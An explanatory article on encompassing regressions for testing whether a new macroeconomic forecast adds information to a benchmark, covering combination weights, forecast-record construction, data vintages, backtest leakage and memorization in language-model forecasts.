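# Encompassing regressions in macroeconomic forecasting: testing whether a new forecast adds information to a benchmark

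## What it means for a forecast to add information

An encompassing regression is a statistical test of whether one forecast contains useful information that another lacks. Economists use it mainly on forecasts of inflation, output and unemployment, where a central bank or finance ministry already publishes a projection (the benchmark forecast) and somebody proposes a new forecast. The new forecast may come from a survey, a small statistical model or machine learning. In a machine-learning forecast, a computer fits a flexible rule, such as a neural network or an average over many decision trees, to past data on what are often a hundred or more possible predictors, without an economist specifying the form of the relationship beforehand.

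Many new forecasts have been less accurate than the benchmark, but that alone is a poor reason to discard them. A less accurate forecast can still improve the benchmark when the two are combined. The errors of the two forecasts determine when this happens.

### Forecast errors

Every forecast has an origin, the date on which the forecaster makes it, and a horizon h, the number of periods ahead that it looks. A projection from the first quarter for inflation in the fourth has h = 3. Write y for the outcome, f1 for the benchmark forecast and f2 for the new one. The errors are outcome minus forecast:

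e1 = y − f1 and e2 = y − f2

If the benchmark forecast of inflation is 2.0%, the new forecast is 2.9%, and inflation comes in at 2.6%, then the benchmark's error e1 is 0.6 percentage points and the new forecast's error e2 is −0.3. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

An evaluation collects T such pairs of errors at one horizon. The usual score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in percentage points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of two points adds as much to the total as four misses of one point. The mean squared error equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, or bias, as Diebold and Lopez (1995) explain in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*. If neither forecast is biased, as assumed for now, the mean squared error is the variance, var(e1) or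 var(e2).

The covariance of the two errors, cov(e1, e2), also matters. With unbiased forecasts, it is the average of the product e1 × e2. Dividing it by the product of the two root mean squared errors gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Two forecasts of the same economy normally have positively correlated errors, because an oil shock or a pandemic that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the other.

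Diebold and Lopez derive the standard properties of good forecasts from one property, which is that an optimal forecast's errors are unpredictable from information available when the forecast was made. The new forecast is part of that information, so if it helps predict the benchmark's errors, the benchmark did not use all the useful information available.

### Accuracy and usefulness are separate questions

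Suppose a benchmark has a root mean squared error of 1.0 and a new forecast has one of 1.1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and the record covers T = 40 forecasts.

The benchmark is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.00 against 1.21, but a gap of that size over forty forecasts could be due to luck. To judge whether it is, statisticians set up a null hypothesis, a default claim that they reject only if the data would be improbable were it true. At the conventional 5% level, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting a true null. Diebold and Mariano (2002, a reprint of their 1995 article) take as their null that the two forecasts are equally accurate, and their test has become the standard one for comparing forecast accuracy.

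A forecast can be useful even if it is less accurate than the benchmark. Diebold and Lopez compare combining forecasts to building a share portfolio, and call it "logically distinct" from picking the most accurate one. An investor may sensibly hold a share with a poor record if it does well when the others do badly. Similarly, a forecaster can use a second forecast whose errors often have the opposite sign to the benchmark's, or are small when the benchmark's are large.

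### The best weight on the new forecast

Combine the two forecasts with a share λ for the new one and 1 − λ for the benchmark:

fc = (1 − λ) f1 + λ f2

The error of the combination is the same weighted average of the two errors, which rearranges to

ec = e1 − λ (e1 − e2)

Its mean squared error is then

var(e1) − 2λ cov(e1, e1 − e2) + λ² var(e1 − e2)

As λ varies, this expression traces a U-shaped curve. Setting its derivative to zero finds the bottom:

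λ = cov(e1, e1 − e2) / var(e1 − e2)

Multiplying out the top and bottom gives the form found in most textbooks:

λ = (var(e1) − cov(e1, e2)) / (var(e1) + var(e2) − 2 cov(e1, e2))

Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, traces this weight to Bates and Granger, who published it in 1969.

The first of the two expressions for λ is also the slope of a regression. A regression fits the straight line that predicts one variable from another with the smallest sum of squared misses, and the slope of that line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. So an analyst can estimate λ by regressing e1 on (e1 − e2):

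e1 = λ (e1 − e2) + ε

Here ε is the part of e1 that the regression doesn't explain, and it equals the error of the combined forecast. Although e1 appears on both sides of the regression, the outcome cancels out of the difference: e1 − e2 = (y − f1) − (y − f2) = f2 − f1. The predictor is therefore the gap between the two forecasts, which can be calculated as soon as both are available. A positive slope means that the outcome tended to be above the benchmark when the new forecast was above it.

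In the running example the covariance is 0.6 × 1.0 × 1.1 = 0.66, so

λ = (1.00 − 0.66) / (1.00 + 1.21 − 1.32) = 0.34 / 0.89 ≈ 0.38

Giving the worse forecast 38% of the weight lowers the mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.87. The root mean squared error falls to about 0.93, a 7% improvement on the benchmark, even though the added forecast is 10% worse than the benchmark on its own.

These figures use the true variances and covariance. An analyst with 40 forecasts has only estimates of them, so the estimated slope will differ from 0.38, and the standard error measures the typical size of the difference. Diebold and Lopez warn that the estimates are worse when the forecasts are similar. The best combination is at least as accurate as either forecast if the true weights are known, but it can be less accurate if the weights are estimated.

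The formula for λ also puts accuracy and usefulness on one scale. With a little algebra it becomes

λ = 1/2 + (var(e1) − var(e2)) / (2 var(e1 − e2))

Two equally accurate forecasts therefore have λ = 1/2, and a less accurate new forecast has a λ below 1/2. Diebold and Mariano's null hypothesis amounts to λ = 1/2, while the claim that the new forecast adds nothing to the benchmark amounts to λ = 0. In the running example, λ lies between these values. A finding of "no significant difference in accuracy" is therefore no argument against using the new forecast. If the two forecasts were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging them would cut the mean squared error by a fifth.

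### When the weight is zero

The formula's numerator is zero when cov(e1, e2) = var(e1), or equivalently when the correlation between the errors equals the benchmark's root mean squared error divided by the new forecast's. Here that ratio is 1.0 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The table keeps both root mean squared errors at these values and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation of e1 and e2 | Best weight λ on the new forecast | Root mean squared error of the combination |
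|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.38 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the value of the new forecast ranges from large to none. At 0.91, the new forecast is the benchmark plus noise. The gap between the two is unrelated to the benchmark's error, so knowing the gap doesn't help improve the benchmark.

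A benchmark encompasses a new forecast when the best combination of the two gives the new one a weight, λ, of zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, give the equivalent definition that the encompassing forecast receives all the weight. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, writes the null hypothesis as E[e1(e1 − e2)] = 0, where E is the long-run average and e1 and e2 are the errors of the benchmark and the new forecast. Under this condition, the benchmark's error is uncorrelated with the gap between the forecasts, which is equivalent to λ = 0. Economists write the regression in several ways, with more or fewer free coefficients, but all of them test this null.

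Encompassing is a relation between two forecasts and is little evidence of the quality of either. For example, a poor benchmark encompasses a new forecast that is just the benchmark plus noise. It can also happen that neither forecast encompasses the other, as in the running example, where λ is neither 0 nor 1. Diebold and Lopez interpret this result as a sign that both underlying models are misspecified, and they expect it to be common because every forecasting model simplifies the economy.

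### What kind of information λ measures

A small model makes the word "information" more concrete. Clements describes a set-up from a 1989 paper by Granger in which each forecaster knows something that the others do not. A stripped-down version has an outcome made of four unrelated parts: a part c that both forecasters know, a part p1 that only the benchmark forecaster knows, a part p2 that only the new forecaster knows, and a shock u that nobody foresees. Each forecaster reports everything they know, so f1 = c + p1 and f2 = c + p2. The errors are e1 = p2 + u and e2 = p1 + u, and the best weight comes out as

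λ = var(p2) / (var(p1) + var(p2))

The shared part c drops out, so the new forecast gets weight only for what its forecaster knows and the benchmark forecaster does not. The running example fits this model if the variances of u, p1 and p2 are 0.66, 0.55 and 0.34.

Combining forecasts also has limits in this model. A forecaster who knew both private parts would miss only the shock u and have a root mean squared error of 0.81. The combined forecast's error is 0.93, because its weights must add up to one. It gives p1 a weight of 0.62 and p2 a weight of 0.38, when both should have a weight of one. Diebold and Lopez treat combining forecasts as a second-best option, for use when deadlines or cost prevent anyone from merging the underlying information into one model. A nonzero λ therefore also suggests to the benchmark's owners that some of the new forecast's data or method is worth adding to their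 model.

Two cases complicate this reading. One is the negative weight in the last row of the table. *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller, 1988) reports negative weights from a comparison of a survey of US forecasters with the commercial forecasts of Data Resources Incorporated (DRI), which came out earlier in the quarter. In Fair and Shiller's explanation, X1 is the early news, X2 is the news that arrives by mid-quarter, and the best forecast is X1 + X2. If only a third of the survey's respondents take the later news into account, the survey average is X1 + X2/3, while DRI's forecast is X1. Three times the survey minus twice DRI gives X1 + X2. The DRI forecast has a weight of −2 although it contains no news that the survey lacks, because it lets the forecaster separate the old news in the survey from the later news and scale up the later news.

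The other case is bias. Clements reports a reworking of Bates and Granger's own example, forecasts of an output index for the British gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. One forecast extrapolated a straight line and the other a constant growth rate. The straight line was far worse, with a sum of squared errors of 263.3 against 84.4, yet giving it a weight of 0.16 lowered the total to 78.8. This resembles the running example, but the gain came mainly from offsetting biases, since the growth-rate forecasts were too high on average and the straight-line forecasts too low. Once each forecast was corrected by its own average past error, the growth-rate forecast alone had a sum of squared errors of 77.0. No weight between 0 and 1 on the straight line could improve on that, and the best weight was −0.22. With 16 forecasts and weights picked in hindsight, none of these numbers is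 firm, but the mechanism is general. Adding a constant to the regression of e1 on (e1 − e2) absorbs a steady bias, so that it does not distort the slope.

### Where the test came from

Forecasters combined forecasts before they used combinations to test whether one forecast adds information to another. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of some 200 publications, describes Bates and Granger's 1969 article as one of the founding works on combination. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972), which assessed a large model with many equations, introduced the use of combination as a test. Clemen reports that Nelson, and later Cooper and Nelson (1975), combined forecasts from econometric models with forecasts from ARIMA models, which use only a series' own past, and that the combinations had significantly smaller errors. The large models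 therefore did not capture all the information in the series' own past.

Granger and Newbold turned this into a standard in 1973, calling a forecast conditionally efficient if combining it with a rival could not make it more accurate. As Clements recounts, they thought beating an ARIMA forecast was too easy a test for an econometric one, because econometric forecasters could also draw on outside knowledge that ARIMA models don't contain. They thought the ARIMA forecast should get no weight when the two are combined.

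Chong and Hendry (1986) introduced the word "encompassing" to forecast evaluation in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. Economy-wide models were too big, and the data too short, for formal tests of the whole system, so they proposed a "limited information" test. The only thing it needs from a model's owners is their forecasts. Much of its appeal today is that an outsider can run it on a central bank's judgemental projection or a neural network's forecasts without knowing how either was produced.

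Fair and Shiller applied the method to real US forecasts. They regressed the actual change in real gross national product (GNP) on the changes that two forecasters had predicted, with a separate coefficient for each, and took a coefficient of zero as a sign that a forecast added no information to the other. Over 40 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1976 to 1986, the forecasts from DRI and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates were so alike that neither was significant when both were included. Fair's own model added information to both. Fair was testing a model he had built, but he and Shiller made the comparison carefully, using the version that existed in 1976 and re-estimating it each quarter on earlier data only.

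*Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (Fair and Shiller, 1990) also uses only out-of-sample forecasts when it compares families of models. Their 1988 paper explains why with an extreme case. A model with as many parameters as data points fits its sample perfectly. If its fitted values enter the regression as forecasts, they get a coefficient of one, whether or not the model can predict anything.

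## Assembling two comparable forecast records

The regression needs three columns: the outcomes, the benchmark forecasts and the new forecasts. Most of the work goes into building these columns, because the regression produces a λ even when they are badly matched. If the new forecast uses later data than the benchmark, or comes from a model already fitted to the outcomes, λ can be large even though the new method would not help anyone forecasting today.

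### The same target and the same horizon

"Inflation in 2027" can mean the rise in prices over the four quarters to the end of 2027, or the average price level of 2027 compared with the average of 2026. When inflation is changing fast, these can differ by a percentage point or more, so the record has to name the exact series and calculation. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bank of England now evaluates its own forecasts. It measures inflation as the four-quarter change in the consumer price index (CPI) after the Bank's own seasonal adjustment, which differs slightly from the headline figure.

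Annual averages need particular care, because data published before the year begins already determine part of them. Andersson, Aranki and Reslow (2016) show in *Adjusting for Information Content when Comparing Forecast Performance* that a year's average growth depends on seven quarterly growth rates, starting with the second quarter of the previous year. Once the previous year's fourth-quarter figure is out, a forecaster has 6/16 of the information needed to calculate the annual figure, and the first-quarter figure raises that to 10/16. Two forecasts of the same annual figure are therefore hardly comparable if one was made before the first-quarter release and the other after it.

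The kind of point forecast also matters. The Bank publishes the mode, the single most likely outcome, but the mean gives the smallest expected squared error. If the Bank thinks the risks to inflation are skewed upward, it will deliberately publish a mode below its mean, and a new forecast of the mean can get weight in the regression because of that difference. Abiry and colleagues describe the gap as usually small, with some notable exceptions. The Bank also publishes its mean projections, so an analyst can use those instead.

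Horizon labels vary between sources. The Bank counts the quarter of publication as h = 0 and forecasts up to h = 12. Chang and Levinson (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, count from the Federal Reserve's next rate-setting meeting, so if that meeting is in April, a first-quarter forecast made in late March is labelled as a forecast for the previous quarter. Storing each forecast's calendar date and target quarter avoids the confusion.

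### The same information

Suppose a central bank finishes its forecast on 1 May, the statistics office then publishes April's inflation, and a researcher runs a new model on 15 May. The outcome is the sum of a part c that was predictable on 1 May, a part n that became predictable from the data released over the next two weeks, and an unforeseeable shock u. The benchmark is f1 = c. If the researcher simply reran the central bank's own model on the newer data, the result would be f2 = c + n. The gap between the forecasts would be n, the benchmark's error would be n + u, and λ would be 1. The regression would therefore put all the weight on the researcher's forecast, even though it came from the same model and differed only in using two more weeks of data.

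A worse model can also pass the test this way. Let the new forecast be c + n + w, where w is pure noise. Then

λ = var(n) / (var(n) + var(w))

With variances of 0.34 for n, 0.55 for w and 0.66 for u, this setup reproduces the running example: root mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.1, a correlation of 0.6 and λ = 0.38. If the researcher had run the model on 1 May, the new forecast would have been the benchmark plus noise, with a root mean squared error of 1.24 and a λ of zero. The three columns alone do not show whether the λ of 0.38 comes from the date of the run or from real insight in the new model.

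Two weeks of news would rarely explain a third of the error variance in forecasts a year ahead, but it can matter a great deal for forecasts of the current quarter. Chang and Levinson collected the Federal Reserve staff's roughly weekly forecasts of US output and inflation from 2001 to 2011. The typical error fell steadily as data arrived, and fell fastest around the start of the quarter being forecast. Andersson and colleagues simulated seven equally able forecasters whose publication calendars gave them average horizons of between 11 and 14 months. The forecaster with the shortest horizon had the lowest average absolute error over a single year about 40% of the time, compared with the one time in seven expected by chance.

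The clean solution is to run the new model only on data up to the benchmark's data cut-off, which normally comes some days before publication. If the new forecast is a survey or was produced by someone else, the analyst can use the last one made before the cut-off. It will be slightly out of date, so a positive λ is more convincing, but a λ near zero may only reflect the delay. Published forecasts seldom have matching dates. In *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019) compare the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for each rate-setting meeting, with two surveys of private forecasters. They warn readers that the timing does not match, since one survey comes out around the tenth of each month and the other in the middle of each quarter.

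The choice of official forecast also affects how hard the test is. Chang and Levinson's data contain about 90 current-quarter GDP forecasts a year, only eight of them from Greenbooks. For GDP forecasts made more than two weeks before a meeting, the staff's revisions predicted the errors that followed, a sign that the staff had adjusted too little to the news. This pattern disappeared in the last two weeks before a meeting. Testing a new forecast against the mid-cycle updates would therefore mean using a weaker benchmark than the one policymakers rely on.

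### Which version of the outcome

Statistics offices revise most economic data as fuller sources come in. A data vintage is the version of a series available on a given date, and GDP growth for a single quarter can have a dozen values in successive vintages. The forecast evaluator has to choose which of these values to use as the outcome, y.

Abiry and colleagues describe a rule in which the outcome for a quarter is the figure published 13 quarters later, or the latest available figure if that vintage does not exist yet. (They write k = 12 because they count from the first release, which comes one quarter after the quarter in question.) The wait is mainly for GDP, which Britain's Office for National Statistics estimates separately from production, income and spending. It reconciles the three estimates in its annual Blue Book, and 13 quarters leave time for at least two full reconciliations.

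Inflation in the third quarter of 2022 shows how the rule works. The Bank's November 2021 forecast, three quarters ahead, was 4.42%. The first outturn, in the November 2022 vintage, was 10.02%. Thirteen quarters after 2022 Q3 is 2025 Q4, and the November 2025 vintage has 10.00%. The benchmark's error is therefore

e1 = 10.00 − 4.42 = 5.58 percentage points

With the first outturn it would be 5.60. The difference comes from the Bank's updated seasonal factors, since the statistics office does not revise the CPI itself. The date of the forecast matters far more here than the vintage of the outcome. The Bank's forecasts for the same quarter were 6.70% in February 2022, 9.46% in May and 9.93% in August. A February forecast compared with the November one would start with an advantage of 2.3 points, even if it were a copy of the Bank's own.

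The choice of GDP vintage can change how accurate a forecast appears. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) measures errors since August 2021 against both the earliest data and data three years old. For growth in the year to the current quarter, the root mean squared error is 0.5 points against the earliest data and 1.4 against the three-year-old data, while the average error rises from 0.0 to 0.9. One year ahead, the root mean squared error is slightly lower against the three-year-old data, at 1.2 instead of 1.4.

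The effect on λ depends on the revision, r. Because r raises e1 and e2 equally, the gap between the forecasts stays the same, and the numerator of λ changes by cov(r, f2 − f1). If revisions are uncorrelated with the gap, λ is unchanged on average, though the estimate usually becomes less precise because e1 is noisier. A constant in the regression absorbs the average revision. If the new forecast tends to be above the benchmark when statisticians later revise growth up, λ rises. This increase is appropriate under the 13-quarter rule because the new forecast is closer to the truth, but that improvement has no value to a trader who needs to predict the next published number.

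The rule has drawbacks, which Abiry and colleagues partly acknowledge. After three years the statistics office may have changed its definitions or methods, so that the outcome is no longer quite what the forecaster set out to predict. The most recent outcomes are also less mature than the rest. With data up to November 2025, the rule could not yet be applied to the twelve quarters from 2022 Q4 onwards, in a record that begins in 2015. Studies of US forecasts often use earlier figures. Berge and colleagues take the second official release of GDP, and Chang and Levinson take the third, which appears about 25 weeks after the quarter starts. Any of these is defensible if the analyst picks it before seeing the results, and running the regression on both an early and a mature vintage shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

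### Assumed paths for interest rates and energy

Many official forecasts are conditional, meaning that they describe what should happen if certain variables follow an assumed course, or conditioning path. The Bank of England takes the path of its own policy rate from financial markets and assumes that fiscal policy follows announced government plans. Its conventions have changed over time. Before August 2004 its headline projections assumed a constant policy rate. From August 2019 to November 2022 it held oil and gas prices at their latest level, a random walk assumption, and then went back to using futures prices.

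The *Forecast Evaluation Report* explains how assuming that the government will follow its announced plans can cause predictable forecast errors. If investors expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they will also expect higher interest rates. The Bank's forecast then includes the higher rates, which hold growth down, but leaves out the extra spending, which would push growth up. As a result, its GDP forecast is too low on average in such periods. A machine-learning model trained on market prices and business surveys does not have to assume announced plans, so its forecasts will tend to be above the Bank's at those times, as will the outcome. Its λ will be positive, and its owner may attribute to the algorithm a gain that came from the Bank's convention on fiscal policy.

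Unforeseeable errors in the conditioning paths do not have this effect. The Bank's August 2021 forecast was 8.2 percentage points too low for inflation's peak in late 2022, and Abiry and colleagues attribute 5.7 points of that error to news in those paths, mostly about energy and world prices. A new forecast made in August 2021 would have missed the same news, so this part of the error belongs to the shared shock u and adds nothing to λ.

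Berge and colleagues tested whether forecasters handle interest-rate paths properly. This mattered especially for the Greenbook, which for long periods assumed an unchanged policy rate but was still about as accurate as private forecasts. They regressed errors in forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and unemployment on the latest revision to the projected interest rate. If forecasters had worked the new path into the rest of the forecast correctly, the revision should not predict the errors. From 1984 on, it mostly didn't. The main exception was unemployment in the Greenbook: when Fed staff raised the projected policy rate by a quarter of a point, their unemployment forecast for four quarters ahead turned out too high by a tiny 0.02 to 0.03 points. The regressions also control for the eventual error in the interest rate itself, so they test how well forecasters used the path. They don't test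 whether the path was a poor guess, which a new forecast can exploit.

The direct check is to run the new model twice, once with its own projected paths and once with the official ones. If λ is positive in the first run and close to zero in the second, the new information was about interest rates, energy or fiscal policy. That information may still be useful, but it is a reason to change the assumption and perhaps not the model. The two runs can differ a lot. In Abiry and colleagues' comparison, a 20-variable statistical model's root mean squared error for inflation four quarters ahead was 1.73 times the Bank's when the model projected the paths itself, and 1.13 times when it used the Bank's paths.

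### How future data leak into a backtest

A new model usually has no forecasting history, so its owner creates one by backtesting, which means producing the forecast the model would have made at each past forecast origin. These forecasts are out-of-sample only if they use no information from after their origin.

Revised data are the most common way for later information to leak into a forecast record. Today's GDP series, cut off at 2021 Q3, differs from the one a forecaster had in November 2021. Four-quarter growth includes quarters that have already passed when the forecast is made, so revised data for those quarters supply part of the answer. The Bank's staff avoid this by re-estimating their comparison models every quarter on the data vintage and conditioning paths of the time.

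Standardising is easier to overlook. Many machine-learning methods work better if each series is first rescaled by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both have to be calculated from data before each origin, as do any seasonal factors, filled-in missing values or selections of "relevant" predictors. Suppose inflation averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 up to 2020, and 3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 once the following years are included. A reading of 2.8% in 2020 is one standard deviation above average on the data available at the time, but slightly below average on the full-sample figures. A model given the full-sample value is therefore using information about the much higher inflation that followed.

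Machine-learning methods also have settings that a researcher must choose, such as the number of decision trees or the penalty on large coefficients. If the researcher picks the settings with the smallest errors over 2015–2025 and then reports accuracy over 2015–2025, the outcomes have helped to choose the forecasts. Tuning should use only outcomes already published at each origin, so for a forecast four quarters ahead the latest usable practice forecast is more than a year old. (Trying many models and reporting the best has a similar effect even when each model is clean, a problem for the section on estimated and selected models.)

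Even a small leak of the outcome into a forecast can make it appear to add information. Suppose a benchmark has an error variance of 1, and a new forecast copies it, moves a tenth of the way towards the true outcome, and adds noise with a variance of 0.1. The covariance of e1 with the gap is 0.1 and the variance of the gap is 0.11, so λ = 0.91. The combination cuts the mean squared error by 9%, which would be a notable gain in many forecasting papers without leaks.

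### Language models and remembered data

Large language models learn from text that includes news reports of past inflation and GDP figures. A backtest of such a model can leak future information even when its inputs are correctly dated, because the model learned the outcomes in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, showed that models reproduce exact economic values from before their training cut-off. They argue that forecasting skill within that period cannot be measured, because a correct answer could come from either skill or memory. Telling the models to use only information available at a past date didn't help, and neither did masking names and dates, which the models worked out from the remaining context.

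Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured how well language models recall 2,226 dated US facts, including monthly economic data, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Each question offered a few candidate answers. The main score covered cases where repeating last month's value would give the wrong answer, plus all the Federal Reserve decisions, and chance accuracy was about 27%. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time. In a separate question, it said it knew the answer for only 38% of the facts, but it answered 61% of the others correctly. When the prompt told it to answer as of the month before, the share of answers it labelled as prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so the instruction made remembered figures look like predictions.

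*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), found that language models mix first releases with later revisions when they recall data, and figures for one period with those for neighbouring periods. Revised data can therefore also leak into a language model's backtest, and there is no data file that an auditor could inspect.

Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected US inflation forecasts from ChatGPT in real time. These were largely inaccurate and stale, although its forecasts from simulated past dates had looked comparable to existing benchmarks.

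Some researchers test whether a model relied on memorized data instead of discarding the backtest. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model given undated inputs could still estimate the University of Michigan's consumer index to within 2.2 points on average, so it plainly had some knowledge of the period. The paper tested whether the forecasts inherited the errors in that knowledge. A forecast copied from memory would move one for one with the recall error. The estimated coefficient was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.12, which rules out wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against partial recall, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that any memorization a test detects is only a lower bound.

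The safer remedy is to test only after the training cut-off. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) supports this by asking a model whether a share rose or fell on a given date, with "unknown" as a third option. A model with a December 2023 cut-off assigned a probability below 0.0001 to "rose" or "fell" in all 7,806 queries about 2024. Qian and colleagues recommend testing the model itself to find where its knowledge ends. In their tests, the measured date matched the developer's stated cut-off for GPT-5 but was ten quarters earlier than the stated one for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Where the two dates differ, the later one is safer.

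Both the forecast origin and the outcome have to come after the model's training cut-off. Suppose a model whose training data run to September 2024 produces a forecast for 2025 Q2 dated 2024 Q2. The model has no record of the outcome, but it has a quarter more information than the benchmark, which is the timing problem again. Meeting both conditions leaves a short record. GPT-5's cut-off falls in 2024 Q3, so one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the following quarter onwards had produced seven outcomes by 2026 Q3, compared with 40 in the running example. Each new model with a later cut-off needs a new record. Training a separate model for each past year would give a longer record, but the versions that Qian and colleagues tested were so small that they scored near chance both before and after their cut-offs.

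Logging forecasts before each release ensures that a model can't be recalling the published figure. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) logged hourly forecasts of 16 US indicators over six months, using models with web search. When the models kept forecasting after an official release, their answers moved straight to the published figure. A model with web search can also read the benchmark forecast. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it, but anyone running an encompassing regression on such a model should save the pages it retrieved.

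### What to record at each origin

Almost all of this information is easy to save on the day of the forecast but hard to reconstruct later. The table uses the Bank's November 2021 forecast as an example benchmark.

| Item | Benchmark: inflation in 2022 Q3 | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Four-quarter CPI inflation, Bank's seasonal adjustment; mode | Same series and calculation; note whether mean or mode |
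| Horizon | h = 3, counting 2021 Q4 as zero | Same quarter, with the calendar date of the run |
| Data cut-off | Quarterly data to 2021 Q3, plus the date of the last monthly release used | No later than the benchmark's |
| Input data | November 2021 vintage | Saved copy of every series as it stood that day |
| Assumed paths | Policy rate from markets; oil and gas prices flat; announced fiscal plans | The model's own paths, and a second run on the benchmark's |
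| Method | Models plus staff and committee judgement | Code, settings, scaling factors and the date they were fixed |
| Language models only | – | Exact model version, stated and measured cut-off, prompt, pages retrieved |
| Forecast | 4.42% | Unrounded value |
| Outcome, added later | 10.02% at first release; 10.00% under the 13-quarter rule | Identical to the benchmark's |

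## Choosing the regression and the alternative hypothesis

Once the three columns are ready, the analyst has to choose a regression and an alternative hypothesis. Economists write the encompassing regression in several ways, each with different restrictions. These versions often lead to the same conclusion, but on some data they lead to opposite ones.

### Four forms of the regression

In the table, α is a constant, ε is the unexplained part and y0 is the last value of the outcome known when the forecasters made their forecasts.

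| Form | Regression | What it fixes in advance | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | e1 = λ (e1 − e2) + ε | The weights sum to one, and there is no constant | λ = 0 |
| (b) | y = α + β1 f1 + β2 f2 + ε | Nothing about the weights | β2 = 0 |
| (c) | e1 = α + δ f2 + ε | The benchmark has a weight of one | δ = 0 |
| (d) | y − y0 = α + β1 (f1 − y0) + β2 (f2 − y0) + ε | Weight that the forecasts do not get goes to y0 | β2 = 0 |

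The slope in form (a) is the best weight λ. Adding f1 to both sides gives y = (1 − λ) f1 + λ f2 + ε, which is form (b) with no constant and with weights that sum to one. Fair and Shiller object to both restrictions. If both forecasts are noise, both weights should be zero, which is impossible if they must sum to one. Without a constant, two worthless forecasts of a variable that averages 2% would still get nonzero weights, because they would stand in for the average. Fair and Shiller add that Granger and Newbold imposed the sum of one without arguing for it.

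Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, calculate β2 in two steps, which makes form (b) easier to interpret. The analyst first regresses y and f2 separately on a constant and f1, then regresses the residuals of y on those of f2. The slope in this last regression is β2. It measures whether the part of the new forecast unrelated to the benchmark helps to explain the part of the outcome that the benchmark misses.

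Form (c) is Chong and Hendry's, with a constant added. It fixes the benchmark's weight at one and regresses the benchmark's error on the new forecast. This makes the test weak when the two forecasts have a lot in common. In the running example, f1 = c + p1 and f2 = c + p2, where c is known to both forecasters. If c has a variance of 1, the coefficient on the new forecast is 0.38 in form (a), 0.49 in form (b) and 0.25 in form (c). If the variance is 3, the coefficient in form (c) drops to 0.10, because most of the movement in f2 then comes from c, which is unrelated to the benchmark's error. The coefficient in form (b) is still 0.42.

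The weights in form (b) add up to 1.17 when c has a variance of 1, because β1 is 0.68. Form (b) gives each private part more weight than form (a) does, but it gives c slightly too much. The root mean squared error of the combination is 0.91, compared with 0.93 in form (a).

Fair and Shiller's own regression is form (d). They were forecasting the level of real GNP, which grows over time, so any sensible forecast of the level is almost perfectly correlated with the outcome and with every other forecast. Taking changes from the last known value removes the common trend. Moving y0 to the right-hand side shows what the form assumes:

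y = α + β1 f1 + β2 f2 + (1 − β1 − β2) y0 + ε

If both forecasts are worthless, the prediction in form (d) is the last known value, y0, plus the average change. In form (b) it would be the average level, which is a poor guess for a growing economy. If the weights sum to one, y0 drops out, and form (d) is the same as form (a) with a constant.

Form (d) also needs a rule for data revisions, because y0 in today's data differs from the y0 that the forecasters saw. Fair and Shiller applied each forecaster's predicted change to the revised starting level, so a forecast of 1% growth still implies 1% growth after the revision.

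### A small dataset on which the forms disagree

The invented inflation figures below cover eight quarters and two comparisons. In comparison A, the benchmark moves in the same direction from 2% as inflation but twice as far, and the new forecast is noise around 2%. In comparison B, the benchmark is well scaled, and the new forecast is always exactly 0.6 percentage points too high.

| Quarter | y | A: f1 | A: f2 | B: f1 | B: f2 |
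|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In comparison A, form (a) gives λ = 0.48 with a standard error of 0.08, a clear rejection of the null. Form (b) gives β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0 exactly. The new forecast gets about half the weight in form (a) because mixing in any number near 2 pulls an overreacting benchmark back towards the average. The combination reduces the root mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.22, but a constant forecast of 2.0 would get a weight of 0.5 and reduce the error slightly further, to 0.20. The benchmark's owners need to halve their forecast's movements, which they can do without the new forecast.

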